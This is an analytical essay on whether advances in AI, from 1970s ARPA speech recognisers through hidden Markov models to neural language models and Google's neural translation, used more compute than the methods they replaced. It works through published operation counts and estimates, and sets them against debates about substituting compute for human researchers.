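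Language models fall between these cases. They learn mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes, so developers get a huge amount of human knowledge without paying anyone to encode it. Developers then pay for further human work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. A 2026 essay on Econlib, an economics website, argues from this that human insight has shifted from encoding intelligence to steering trained systems, but it gives no figures for the labour involved. One reader objected that AI companies are trying to automate AI research, which could reduce the human role in designing the methods too.

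Preparing training data is now a large business. On Millidge's estimate of their revenue, Scale AI and Surge AI each take in far more every year than DENDRAL's thousands of hours of work could have cost. Modern systems do vastly more than identify molecules, so this doesn't show that they need more labour for the same result. Compute has replaced most of the writing of explicit rules, but its effect on total human work is unknown, because nobody seems to have counted the hours each approach needs for the same task.

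Brooks also doubted that compute would keep getting cheaper, because progress in chips was slowing and faster chips used more power. Epoch AI's figures show that prices have kept falling so far. His warning that only very large companies could afford to train many of the leading networks was more accurate, because training costs have risen faster than compute prices have fallen.

### Can laboratories replace researchers with compute?

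Inventing new methods is another kind of human work, and AI laboratories may be able to replace some of it with compute. A laboratory with more researchers can design its experiments more carefully and run fewer of them, while one with more compute can test more ideas instead of choosing between them. But some ideas may work only at large scale, and careful thought can't replace the experiments needed to test those.

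Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this using the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If a laboratory chooses the cheapest mix of research compute K and labour H, then under their model

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and the laboratory spends a larger share of its money on compute as it gets cheaper. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, and adding one without the other soon stops helping.

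Their data contain 27 observations, each for one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Comparing raw compute with labour gives a σ of 2.58. With that value, a tenfold fall in the price of compute would lead laboratories to use about 380 times as much compute per researcher and spend 38 times as much on it.

Whitfill and Wu then measured research compute by the number of experiments it could run at the size of the largest current models. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, experiments and researchers are perfect complements, so more researchers would produce no extra progress without more experiments.

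The results conflict because the price of an operation fell while the price of a full-size experiment rose. If the price of an operation falls tenfold but the largest models come to need 1,000 times as many operations, a full-size experiment costs 100 times as much. Over the period, compute took a growing share of the laboratories' research spending. If compute is measured in operations, that share grew as compute became cheaper, as one would expect if it could substitute for researchers. If compute is measured in full-size experiments, the share grew even though the price rose faster than wages, which suggests that researchers couldn't take its place.

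Both estimates have problems. If the raw-compute model were right, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't change its result, but doing so changes the result completely. The experiment-based estimate has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant. Once the calculation accounts for training compute, only staff numbers vary, so the result is weak evidence about experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong for this reason.

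The ratio of one third is also doubtful. Denain and Wu's figures for the same year suggest that OpenAI used far more compute on other development work than on final training runs, though the two studies may define training differently. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, both values of σ stay the same, but if the error changes over time, it could distort them. The staff figures include people who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

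Later work treats the question as open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour and experimental compute among the possible bottlenecks in AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of interdependent tasks, so the tasks only people can do limit the value of automating the rest. Under that model, even if a laboratory automated most of its programming, its progress could still depend on a few researchers choosing what to test.

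## Did each new method of speech recognition use more compute than the last?

New methods of speech recognition sometimes used more compute than earlier ones and sometimes less. Researchers first relied on hand-written knowledge, then statistical models, then deep networks. Computers in the 1970s were so slow that engineers counted operations, so some of these methods can be compared directly. An early statistical recogniser did more computing than the knowledge-based program it beat, but the program that won the main contest of the decade did less than its closest rival. Hidden Markov models then needed much less computing per word than the template systems before them, though at first they made more mistakes. Deep networks probably needed far more compute, especially in training, but there is less evidence for that step.

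### The ARPA speech project

In 1971, ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, set a five-year goal of building programs that understand speech. The programs had to handle sentences spoken without pauses between words, using a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted grammar. They had to misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and take at most a few seconds to process each second of speech on a computer that performed 100 million instructions per second. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* puts this limit at about 300 million instructions per second of speech. An instruction is one step of a program, such as fetching a number or comparing two. These figures therefore aren't FLOP, but they allow a rough comparison between programs of the same period.

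Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie-Mellon University built the two best systems. One of them, Hearsay-II, consisted of separate programs for syllables, words, grammar and so on, each containing one kind of human knowledge about speech. The programs wrote their guesses into a shared database called the blackboard, where other programs could extend or reject them. A scheduler chose which guess to work on next. If the sound could have been either "tell" or "till", for example, the grammar program might determine which word the speaker had said.

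Harpy used much of the same knowledge but combined it beforehand. A separate program turned the grammar into a map of all permitted word sequences, replaced each word with a map of its possible pronunciations, and adjusted the sounds where one word runs into the next. For a vocabulary of 1,011 words, this produced a network of 15,000 nodes in which every route from start to finish was a sentence that someone might say. To recognise a sentence, Harpy worked through the sound from beginning to end, scoring the routes that fitted it so far and dropping any that fell too far behind the best. This method, called beam search, typically compared the sound with only about 3% of the nodes.

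*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reproduces the table of results from the end of the project in 1976. The other two entrants in the table are HWIM, from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, and a system from SDC.

| System | Test sentences | Words that could come next, on average | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
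|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| SDC | 54 | 105 | 76% | 92 |
| HWIM | 124 | 196 | 56% | 500 |

Harpy was the only system that clearly met the goals, and it used the least compute, less than a tenth of the budget. But HWIM and the SDC system had much harder tasks. HWIM answered questions about travel planning, and its grammar allowed about 196 words at each point, six times as many as Harpy's. We therefore can't infer much about the efficiency of HWIM's method from the 500 million instructions it used.

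Only Harpy and Hearsay-II ran the same task on the same test data, and Harpy needed a third as many instructions. In the three months after the project officially ended, Hearsay-II's developers reduced its count to 60 million, twice Harpy's figure. Reddy gives a wider range, reporting that Hearsay-II was 2 to 20 times slower. The difference in accuracy is less certain than the difference in speed, because Hearsay-II's 9% error rate represents only two mistakes in 22 sentences. Reddy also reports that Hearsay-II misunderstood 16% of about 100 sentences from the training data with the simpler grammar, which is stronger evidence that Harpy was more accurate.

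Harpy's 28 million instructions per second of speech don't include building its network, which took 13 hours on a PDP-10, a large computer of the time. If that machine performed a million instructions per second, building the network took as much compute as recognising 28 minutes of speech. Hearsay-II used 85 million instructions per second of speech, so Harpy's total, including building the network, would have been lower after about 14 minutes of speech. A developer who changed the vocabulary or grammar had to rebuild the network, though, and the compute this required rose steeply as the language became more complex.

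### Did the statistical method win?

Sutton counts this contest as a win for compute-heavy hidden Markov models over hand-built knowledge. Part of what he describes did happen, but it happened inside Reddy's group, two years before the final tests.

Hearsay-I, the group's first system, used hand-written knowledge to search for the most promising interpretation. In 1974, James Baker demonstrated Dragon, which treated speech as a Markov process and put all its knowledge into one network with a probability for each step from state to state. Dragon searched every path through the network at once, so it always found the best one. Reddy reports that it got 51% of sentences wrong, against 69% for Hearsay-I. It used 14 to 50 million instructions per second of speech, compared with 3 to 15 million for the older system. Those ranges suggest a three- to fivefold increase, while Reddy's own summary is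 that Dragon was 5 to 10 times slower. Either way, the statistical method won on accuracy and used more compute, as Sutton says. (Hearsay-I did much better on tasks its developers had carefully prepared it for. On chess moves it got 21% of sentences wrong with only 2 million instructions.)

Harpy came out of a comparison of these two systems. *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), Lowerre's doctoral thesis, describes how Harpy kept Dragon's single network but removed the transition probabilities, a basic part of a Markov model. Harpy learned its sound patterns from recordings and some of its pronunciations semi-automatically, but people wrote the grammar and the rules for joining words. Harpy, which won the contest, therefore combined a search method from the statistical system with a good deal of human knowledge.

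Harpy also used far less compute than a full-sized Dragon would have. Dragon's compute grew roughly in line with the number of states in its network, and its largest test network had 2,356. If that network required 50 million instructions, the top of Dragon's range, then one with as many states as Harpy had nodes would have needed about 300 million. That would have used up the entire ARPA compute budget and been about ten times what Harpy needed. This estimate treats Dragon's states and Harpy's nodes as equivalent, which is only roughly right.

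Sutton's description of the contest is therefore wrong on two points, since the winner wasn't a hidden Markov model and didn't use more compute than its direct rival. Knowledge also reduced compute in Hearsay-II's own tests. When its scheduler chose the most promising guesses, the system got 29% of test sentences wrong, compared with 48% when it processed everything in no particular order, and it took less than half the time. Reddy called speech one of the few areas of AI where extra knowledge made a system both faster and more accurate.

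His broader argument has more support. Erman and colleagues think Harpy was more accurate partly because its efficiency let it search more of the possible interpretations. Hearsay-II had to discard doubtful guesses early, sometimes including the right one, while Harpy could keep them. Because each run took little compute, Harpy's developers could also test and tune it much more thoroughly. Harpy needed fewer operations in total but put more of them into a simple, uniform search. When discussing whether the approach could handle larger languages, Erman and colleagues noted that Harpy's network could grow as memory became cheaper. They also credit Harpy's better rules for the joins between words, which were human knowledge that Hearsay-II could equally have used.

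### From templates to hidden Markov models

By the early 1980s, many recognisers worked by matching speech against templates, which are stored recordings of each word. Replacing them with hidden Markov models was a change within the statistical paradigm, since template systems also learn from examples. But its effect on compute is the best documented in the history of speech recognition, because a team at Bell Laboratories tested both methods on the same recordings and counted the operations.

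The task was to recognise single spoken digits. Each system first cut the sound into short slices called frames, about 40 per digit, and described the spectrum of each frame with a small set of numbers. Comparing two frames took nine multiplications.

Nobody says a word at exactly the same speed twice, so a template system can't just compare the first frame with the first, the second with the second and so on. It uses dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes the two recordings until they fit as well as possible. Picture a grid with the frames of the new word along one side and those of the template along the other. Each square holds the mismatch between two frames, and the program looks for the path across the grid with the smallest total mismatch. It works this out square by square, adding each square's mismatch to the best total among the squares that could come just before it.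 Excluding paths that stretch either recording too much leaves about a third of the 1,600 squares, or 533. With 12 templates for each of the ten digits, the count is

10 × 12 × 533 × 9 ≈ 576,000 multiplications per spoken digit.

The Markov system stores one model per digit instead. Each model is a row of five states, roughly the successive sounds of the word, which a speaker passes through from left to right. In the first version, the program replaces each frame with the closest of 64 standard sounds, a step called vector quantisation. It then asks how probable it is that each digit's model would have produced that sequence of sounds. For frame t and state j, it computes

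best(t, j) = largest value over i of [best(t−1, i) × a(i, j)] × b(j, sound at t)

where a(i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and b is the probability that state j produces the observed sound. The score at the last frame and last state tells the program how well the digit fits.

Finding the closest standard sounds takes 64 × 40 × 9, or about 23,000 multiplications. The ten models take 10 × 40 × 5 × 3, or 6,000 multiplications and as many logarithms. The last factor is 3 because each state has at most three possible predecessors. Together, the two steps take about 35,000 operations, roughly one seventeenth of the template system's total.

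*Speaker Independent Isolated Digit Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models* (Levinson, Rabiner and Sondhi, 1983) reports that hidden Markov models cut both time and memory about tenfold at a comparable error rate. The same team's longer paper, *On the Application of Vector Quantization and Hidden Markov Models* (Rabiner, Levinson and Sondhi, 1983), also reports a saving of an order of magnitude. However, "comparable" overstates the Markov models' accuracy, because the team tested templates with and without the 64 standard sounds, and the templates without them made far fewer mistakes than the Markov models.

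| Recogniser | Error, speakers heard in training | Error, ten new speakers | Operations to match one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.5% | 1.3% | 576,000 |
| Templates with 64 standard sounds | 3.5% | 4.5% | about 87,000 |
| Markov models with 64 standard sounds | 3.7% | 7.2% | about 35,000 |

The Markov models did particularly badly on one of the new speakers, but even without him their error rate was 5.2%, against 1.0% for plain templates. Their seventeenfold saving in compute therefore came with considerably lower accuracy.

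The two systems that used standard sounds had almost equal error rates on familiar speakers, so they show how much compute each method needed for the same result. A template system can store the mismatch between every pair of the 64 standard sounds, so it needs one look-up per square of the grid instead of nine multiplications. Counting each look-up as one operation and adding the cost of quantisation gives the 87,000 operations in the table, about 2.5 times as many as the hidden Markov model needed. Most of the well-known saving came from simplifying the sounds, which template systems could do too.

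The Markov system's computing advantage grows with the vocabulary, because the program finds the closest standard sounds only once, whatever the vocabulary's size. Each extra word adds 57,600 multiplications with plain templates and about 1,200 operations with the Markov system. With 100 words, the saving would rise from seventeenfold to about fortyfold. The Bell team tested only the ten digits, so these experiments don't show how the error rates would have compared with 100 words.

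Both systems also had to turn the raw sound into numbers, which took a digital recogniser of the period roughly 200,000 operations per second of speech, or about 100,000 for a spoken digit lasting half a second. Including these operations shrinks the seventeenfold reduction in compute to about fivefold.

Training, unlike recognition, took more computation with Markov models than with templates. Levinson and colleagues describe template training as mostly collecting data, while a Markov system must estimate hundreds of probabilities for each word. But the extra computation was small. Comparing all 39,708 frames in the training set with the 64 standard sounds took about 23 million multiplications. The finished system used about 540,000 fewer operations per digit than plain templates, so it made up for one such pass after recognizing 43 digits, and would have made up for 100 passes after about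 4,200. Fitting the Markov models took less computation per pass, since each frame then involved only the five states of one word.

The shortage of recordings was a bigger problem. The team had to estimate 345 probabilities for each digit's model from about 4,000 frames, and they blamed this for much of the Markov system's lower accuracy. The two methods also made different mistakes. Plain templates correctly identified 31 of the 37 digits that the Markov system got wrong in the first test. Running both methods would have taken only 6% more compute than running the templates alone, and could have brought the error rate below 1% if a program could choose the right answer when they disagreed.

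### Gaussian mixtures

The next improvement spent some of the savings on accuracy. Replacing each frame with one of 64 standard sounds throws away detail. Juang, Rabiner and colleagues (1985), in *Recent Developments in the Application of Hidden Markov Models*, removed this step and described the sounds of each state with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves:

b(x) = c₁N₁(x) + c₂N₂(x) + … + c_K N_K(x)

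Here x is the list of numbers describing a frame, each N is a bell curve with its own centre and spread, and the weights c add up to 1, so a state can represent several ways of pronouncing the same sound. On spoken digits, the resulting system made about as many errors as the best template recognisers, or fewer.

Hidden Markov models matched the old method's best result here, so this is the right place to compare the compute each needed for the same result. Which method needed less depends on the details of the mixture. Suppose each of the 50 states has five bell curves and each frame has eight numbers. A 40-frame digit then requires 10,000 bell-curve calculations. If each curve treats the eight numbers as independent, a calculation takes about 16 multiplications, so the digit takes 160,000, less than a third of what plain templates require. If the curves also describe how the numbers vary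 together, each calculation takes about 72 multiplications. The total is then 720,000, and templates require less compute for ten words.

Hidden Markov models needed a tenth or less of the compute that templates did, but gave a worse result. With five bell curves per state, they would have needed between a third of the templates' compute and slightly more than the templates used to get an equal result. Even the upper figure is far below the large increase that Sutton's account would suggest.

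### Deep networks

Deep networks at first replaced only the Gaussian mixtures in speech recognisers, the combinations of bell curves that estimated how well each frame fitted each state. The network took in each frame with several frames before and after it, and had one output for every state. The recogniser still used a hidden Markov model and searched for the most probable sequence of words. Later systems dropped the Markov model too, and used a recurrent network or a transformer trained to turn sound directly into letters or pieces of words.

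Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, tried to measure how performance depends on compute across several tasks, including Switchboard, a standard speech recognition test made from recorded telephone conversations. Too few of the speech papers gave enough detail about their computing to estimate a trend. The study found that performance depended strongly on compute in image recognition and four other areas. Speech recognition may well be similar, but this is a guess based on those areas.

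A worked example gives a sense of the likely sizes. Suppose a large mixture system has 9,000 states with 40 bell curves each, and describes every frame with 39 numbers. At four operations per number, scoring a frame against every state takes

9,000 × 40 × 39 × 4 ≈ 56 million FLOP.

Its replacement is a network with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units, which receives 11 frames at a time and has 9,000 outputs. The network has about 44.5 million connections, so at two FLOP per connection, scoring a frame takes about 89 million FLOP, only 1.6 times as many as its predecessor.

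In practice the gap would be wider, because a mixture system can skip any state that its search has ruled out. The network can skip the unneeded outputs, but it has to compute all its hidden layers for every frame. If only a tenth of the states remain, recognition takes 5.6 million FLOP per frame with the mixtures and about 56 million with the network, or ten times as much.

The difference in training compute could be much larger. By the rule of six FLOP per connection, the network needs about 267 million FLOP for each frame in each pass over the data. The simplest way to train the mixtures is to decide which state each frame belongs to and then adjust only that state's 40 bell curves. This takes roughly 12,500 FLOP per frame, so the network needs about 21,000 times as many. But developers of better mixture systems also trained them to avoid errors, by running the recogniser over the training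 recordings to find the wrong words it was likely to choose. That can take up to 56 million FLOP per frame, which reduces the ratio to about 5. The increase in training compute could therefore have been anywhere from modest to very large, depending on how developers had trained the mixtures.

Hardware mattered because training took so much computation. At 100 frames per second, 300 hours of speech contain 108 million frames, so one pass takes the network about 2.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A chip that sustains a trillion operations per second finishes the pass in eight hours. Thompson and colleagues report that deep learning models in 2009 were still too slow for large applications, that the first GPU versions ran 5 to 15 times faster, and that the speed-up had passed 35-fold by 2012. On a chip 35 times slower, one pass would take nearly 12 days and ten passes almost four months. A laboratory could hardly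 have developed a recogniser at that speed, since it needs to train many versions to find a good one.

None of this shows how much compute each method needs to reach the same error rate. The network in the example is large because its designers want a lower error rate than the mixtures can reach. A smaller network, or one trained on fewer recordings, might match the mixtures with much less compute. To find out, someone would have to train networks of several sizes on the same recordings, find the size that matches the error rate of the best mixture system, and compare the number of operations each uses.

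The table gives the new method's compute relative to the old one's for each of the four comparisons. The figures for deep networks come from the worked example and aren't measurements.

| Change | Same-result compute | Compute at adoption | Later frontier compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-I to Dragon, 1974 | Unknown | About 3 to 10 times as much, with fewer errors | About 300 million instructions per second of speech for a Harpy-sized network (estimate) |
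| Hearsay-II to Harpy, 1976 | At most about a third, plus 13 hours to build the network | About a third, with fewer errors | Unknown |
| Templates to hidden Markov models, 1983–1985 | About 40% with standard sounds; between a third and slightly more at the templates' best accuracy (estimate) | About one seventeenth for recognition, with more errors; more for training | Unknown |
| Gaussian mixtures to deep networks, around 2010 | Unknown | About 2 to 10 times as much for recognition; 5 to 21,000 times for training (illustration) | Unknown |

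## Did neural language models and translation use more compute than the statistical methods they replaced?

Neural language models and translation systems used far more compute than the statistical methods they replaced. Building a language model from word counts takes very little arithmetic, and networks that matched such models used thousands of times as many operations. Neural translation systems also needed much more compute than phrase-based ones to train, and probably to run. But the older methods ran short of text and memory long before compute, so extra compute alone wouldn't have let them catch up.

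### Counting word sequences

A language model gives a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Speech recognisers and translation programs use these models to pick the most natural of several possible sentences. For decades the standard kind was the n-gram model, which uses only the last few words. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, so a 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it.

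Training such a model is mostly counting. In the text "the cat sat. the cat ran. the dog sat.", "the" occurs three times and "cat" follows it twice, so a 2-gram model gives "cat" a probability of 2/3 after "the". "Dog ran" never occurs, so counting alone would give "ran" a probability of zero after "dog" and rule out the sentence "the dog ran." Smoothing solves this by taking a little from the counts of sequences that did occur and sharing it among all the words.

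Kneser-Ney smoothing, a popular choice for large models, gives a bigger share to words that follow many different words. The tiny text contains eight different pairs of neighbouring words. "Sat" comes second in two of them and "ran" in one, so their shares are 2/8 and 1/8. "Dog" occurs once, before "sat". If the model subtracts 0.5 from that count, it has a probability of 0.5 to share out:

P(sat after dog) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/8 = 0.625

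P(ran after dog) = 0 + 0.5 × 1/8 = 0.0625

A 5-gram model does the same at every length, falling back from four words of context to three, then two, and so on.

The usual score for a language model is its perplexity on text that it hasn't seen. If the model gives the N words of that text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N).

A model that gives three words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3), or 4. This means its predictions are as uncertain, on average, as an even choice among four words, so a lower perplexity is better.

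Training an n-gram model takes one pass over the text to count word sequences, followed by some sorting and division. A second pass would produce the same counts, so the model can't use extra compute unless it gets more text or longer sequences. Its memory needs grow with the text, because it has to store every distinct sequence and most long sequences are rare. *Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation* (Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues, 2013) counted 126 billion tokens of web text and found 59.8 billion different 5-grams. With the shorter sequences included, the model had about 121 billion entries, nearly one for every token in the text.

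### The first large neural language model

An n-gram model treats "cat" and "dog" as unrelated symbols, so a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom doesn't help it predict one about a dog running in a room. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) addressed this with a network that learned a list of numbers for each word along with its other parameters. Words used in similar ways end up with similar lists, so what the network learns about one also applies to the other.

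The network processes every word of the training text in two steps. In the forward pass, it looks up the lists for the preceding words, combines them in a hidden layer and scores every word in the vocabulary. In the backward pass, the program adjusts each connection slightly to make the correct word more probable. It repeats both steps over the whole text several times.

An n-gram model can look up the probability of one word directly, but the neural network has to score all 17,964 words in its vocabulary to compute the probability of any one of them. Bengio and colleagues calculated that this scoring took 99.7% of the network's arithmetic.

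Their largest experiment used 14 million words of Associated Press news. The network had about 10 million connections between its layers and made five passes, so the rule of six FLOP per connection gives

6 × 10 million × 14 million × 5 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

Training the network on 14 million words took 40 processors about three weeks, or 840 processor-days. The n-gram program that Heafield and colleagues wrote a decade later handled about 270,000 tokens per second of processor time, so it could count the same number of words in under a minute. Even if the older processors were ten times slower, the network needed over 100,000 times as much processor time as counting would have.

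The gain was modest. On the news text, Bengio and colleagues averaged the network's predictions with those of a 3-gram model and reached a perplexity of 109, against 117 for the best n-gram model. The gap was wider on the Brown corpus, a smaller and more varied collection of English, where the best combination scored 252, the best network on its own 268, and the best n-gram model 312.

These results don't show how much training the network needed to equal the n-gram model, but they suggest that it could have benefited from more. After five passes over the news text, it still showed no sign of overfitting, which is when a model starts to memorise its training text and does worse on new text. On the Brown corpus, extending the context from two words to four also helped the network but hardly changed the n-gram models.

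### A common test

Ten years later, n-gram models were still the standard. In *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) called them entrenched and blamed this partly on the work of scaling any new method up to large amounts of text. They released about 0.8 billion words of English as a common test and reported the training time of each model they tried.

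Their best results came from recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of the sentence from word to word. In 2016, *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, by Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, used 32 GPUs to train LSTMs, recurrent networks that hold information over longer stretches, on the same text. The table gives CPU-hours for the 2013 experiments and GPU-hours for the 2016 ones.

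| Model | Machine time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Stupid Backoff 5-gram (simplified smoothing) | 80 CPU-hours | 87.9 |
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 300 CPU-hours | 67.6 |
| Recurrent network, 256 units, plus 9-gram features | 1,440 CPU-hours | 58.3 |
| Recurrent network, 1,024 units, plus 9-gram features | 5,760 CPU-hours | 51.3 |
| LSTM, 2,048 units, after one pass | about 32 GPU-hours | 60 |
| LSTM, 2,048 units, after ten passes | about 256 GPU-hours | 45 |
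| Best single LSTM | about 16,100 GPU-hours | 30.0 |

Machine time is a misleading measure of compute here because, as Chelba and colleagues warn, training times depend on the software, and methods spread over many machines lose a lot of time moving data around. By that measure, the smallest recurrent network needed only five times as much computing as the Kneser-Ney model, and the LSTM's first pass needed a tenth as much. At the speed Heafield and colleagues reached, counting 0.8 billion words would take less than one CPU-hour instead of 300, which would raise the fivefold gap to about 1,700-fold.

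An hour on a GPU also involves far more arithmetic than an hour on a CPU. If each word enters the 2,048-unit LSTM as a list of 512 numbers, the LSTM uses about 13.6 million connections per word in training, and one pass through the text takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Counting n-grams in the same text for 51 minutes, at 3 billion steps per second, takes about 9 × 10¹² steps. The LSTM therefore used roughly 7,000 times as many operations to become slightly better than the n-gram model. It probably matched the n-gram model partway through the pass, so the ratio for an equal result is somewhat lower, but still likely in the thousands.

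The ratio would have been higher if Jozefowicz and colleagues had not used a shortcut in training. They compared each correct word with a random sample of 8,192 others instead of all 793,471 words in the vocabulary, which cut the arithmetic in the output layer about 100-fold. The shortcut can't be used to compute exact probabilities from the finished model. For those, the output layer of the best LSTM, which has about 820 million connections, needs about 1.6 billion FLOP per word, while an n-gram model needs a few look-ups.

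The LSTM did use less memory than the best competing models. The best LSTM had about 1 billion parameters, while the strongest recurrent model from 2013, which included many 9-gram features, had 20 billion.

The LSTMs' heavy use of compute gave them room to improve. The best one trained for three weeks, about 500 times as long as the first pass of the smaller one, and halved the perplexity from 60 to 30. By then the networks no longer needed n-gram models beside them, since adding one to a group of ten LSTMs lowered their combined perplexity by only about a point.

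### How far can counting go?

An n-gram model can use more context if it counts longer sequences. *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014) reports that lengthening the sequences from five words to six, seven and eight lowered the perplexity of Kneser-Ney models on the same benchmark from 67.6 to 64.3, 63.2 and 62.9. Each gain was about a third of the previous one, so if that pattern continued, perplexity would level off just below 63. A later, related model that also used sequences with gaps reached 52.9, according to Jozefowicz and colleagues, but it had to store 33 billion numbers.

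The other way is to count more text. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained on up to 2 trillion tokens at Google and produced models with up to 300 billion n-grams. To make this practical, they invented Stupid Backoff, which skips proper smoothing. If a sequence is missing from the counts, it uses the frequency of a shorter one, multiplied by a fixed penalty. Stupid Backoff does badly on 0.8 billion words, as the table shows, but they found that it approached the quality of Kneser-Ney smoothing as the amount of text grew.

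Proper smoothing at this scale took a lot of compute at first. Heafield and colleagues report that the Google team needed 400 machines for two days to build a Kneser-Ney model from 31 billion words. Their own program built one from 126 billion tokens on a single machine in 2.8 days. That is about 1/1,200 as many machine-days per word, though on newer hardware and different text. But the finished model took up 643 gigabytes even after compression, and they had to copy it to a machine with a terabyte of memory to use it.

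Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014), in *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, trained a model on even more text, 975 billion tokens of English from the web. The model contained 500 billion n-grams and took up 5.6 terabytes. On English news it had a perplexity of 58, compared with 93 for a model that combined the standard, much smaller collections. These scores aren't comparable with the benchmark scores above because the test text is different.

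A Kneser-Ney model would need about 5 trillion words of text to reach the LSTM's perplexity of 30, if perplexity kept falling at the rate implied by the web model. The standard English collections came to about 7 billion tokens the year before, so the web model had roughly 140 times as much text. Its perplexity was 37% lower, a fall of about 6% for each doubling of the text. At this rate, getting from 67.6 to 30 would take about 6,000 times as much text as the benchmark provides. Counting those 5 trillion words would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ steps. The best LSTM used about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, assuming its GPUs worked as fast as they did on the smaller network.

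So counting n-grams might have reached the same perplexity with a thousandth of the compute, given enough text and perhaps 20 to 30 terabytes of memory. I wouldn't rely on this estimate, because it extrapolates from one comparison between two quite different kinds of text. For French, the web model had a perplexity of 66, worse than the 61 from the smaller, cleaner collections. The benchmark also favors n-gram models, because its sentences are in random order and a network can't learn anything from the previous sentence. But the calculation does suggest that the networks got much more out of a limited amount of text by using more compute.

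### Three ways to translate

The first translation programs relied on dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists wrote by hand. Such a program analyses the structure of a sentence, rearranges it to suit the other language and fills in the words. Like Mycin, it mainly requires labour rather than compute, and people have to repeat much of that labour for each pair of languages.

Phrase-based translation, the main statistical method, learns from texts that people have already translated. The program works out which words correspond to each other and then collects pairs of matching phrases, such as the French "pomme de terre" and the English "potato". To translate a sentence, it cuts the sentence into phrases, tries different translations and orders, and keeps the version with the highest score:

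score = λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂ + … + λ_M h_M

Each h measures one quality of the translation, such as how often the phrase pairs occurred in the training texts or how probable the result is under an n-gram model. The weights λ come from tuning the system on sample translations.

The giant n-gram models were used mainly in translation. Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation's short word sequences overlap with those in a human translation. Adding the model trained on 126 billion tokens raised the scores of three strong phrase-based systems by 0.8 points each. Buck and colleagues also tested how the benefit for English-to-Spanish translation grows with the amount of text. With 50 million lines of web text, the score rose by 0.5 or 0.6 points, depending on the test. With 1.3 billion lines, it rose by 1.9 points on one test and 1.1 on the other.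 Each doubling of the text therefore added between 0.1 and 0.3 points on average.

Neural translation replaces the phrase table, the n-gram model and the weights with a single system whose parts are trained together. In the recurrent version, an encoder network converts the original sentence into lists of numbers. A decoder network then produces the translation one word at a time, using those lists and the words it has already produced. Later versions added attention, which lets the decoder draw mainly on the relevant part of the original sentence at each step.

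Neural networks at first translated worse than statistical systems. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) describes a phrase-based English-to-French system, built with the default settings of a free toolkit called Moses, that scored 33.3. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), by Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, used that system as its baseline. Their single LSTM scored 26.2, and feeding it each sentence backwards raised the score to 30.6 without extra compute. Only several networks working together beat the baseline, and they still fell short of the best system of the year.

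The network trained at 6,300 words per second, so one pass over a billion words would take 44 hours. The n-gram program from 2013 could count a billion words on one machine in about half an hour. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because a phrase-based system also has to match up the words of the two languages. Still, the network clearly used more compute and, on its own, gave a worse result.

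The networks were more useful as a supplement to the phrase-based system. When five LSTMs helped choose among that system's 1,000 best translations of each sentence, its score rose from 33.3 to 36.5, within half a point of the best result at the time.

### Google's switch

Google's 2016 neural translation system clearly used more compute than the statistical methods. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues describe an LSTM with eight encoder layers and eight decoder layers. They usually trained about ten copies at once, each on eight GPUs. If each of these 80 GPUs sustained a trillion operations per second, one week of training would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Estimated the same way as before, counting 126 billion tokens for an n-gram model took about 10¹⁵ steps.

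The system scored 39.0 BLEU from English to French and 24.2 from English to German. A phrase-based system from Buck and colleagues, which used an n-gram model trained on 52 billion tokens of German web text, scored 21.0 on the same German test. The two groups may have calculated BLEU slightly differently, but probably not differently enough to explain a gap of 3.2 points. At 0.1 to 0.3 points per doubling of the text, the phrase-based system would have needed at least a thousand times more text to catch up. It already used the German text from a crawl of billions of web pages, so more compute could not practically have closed the gap.

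People who compared translations side by side found 60% fewer errors in the neural system's translations than in those from Google's phrase-based service. They judged isolated, simple sentences, so the improvement on ordinary documents may have been different.

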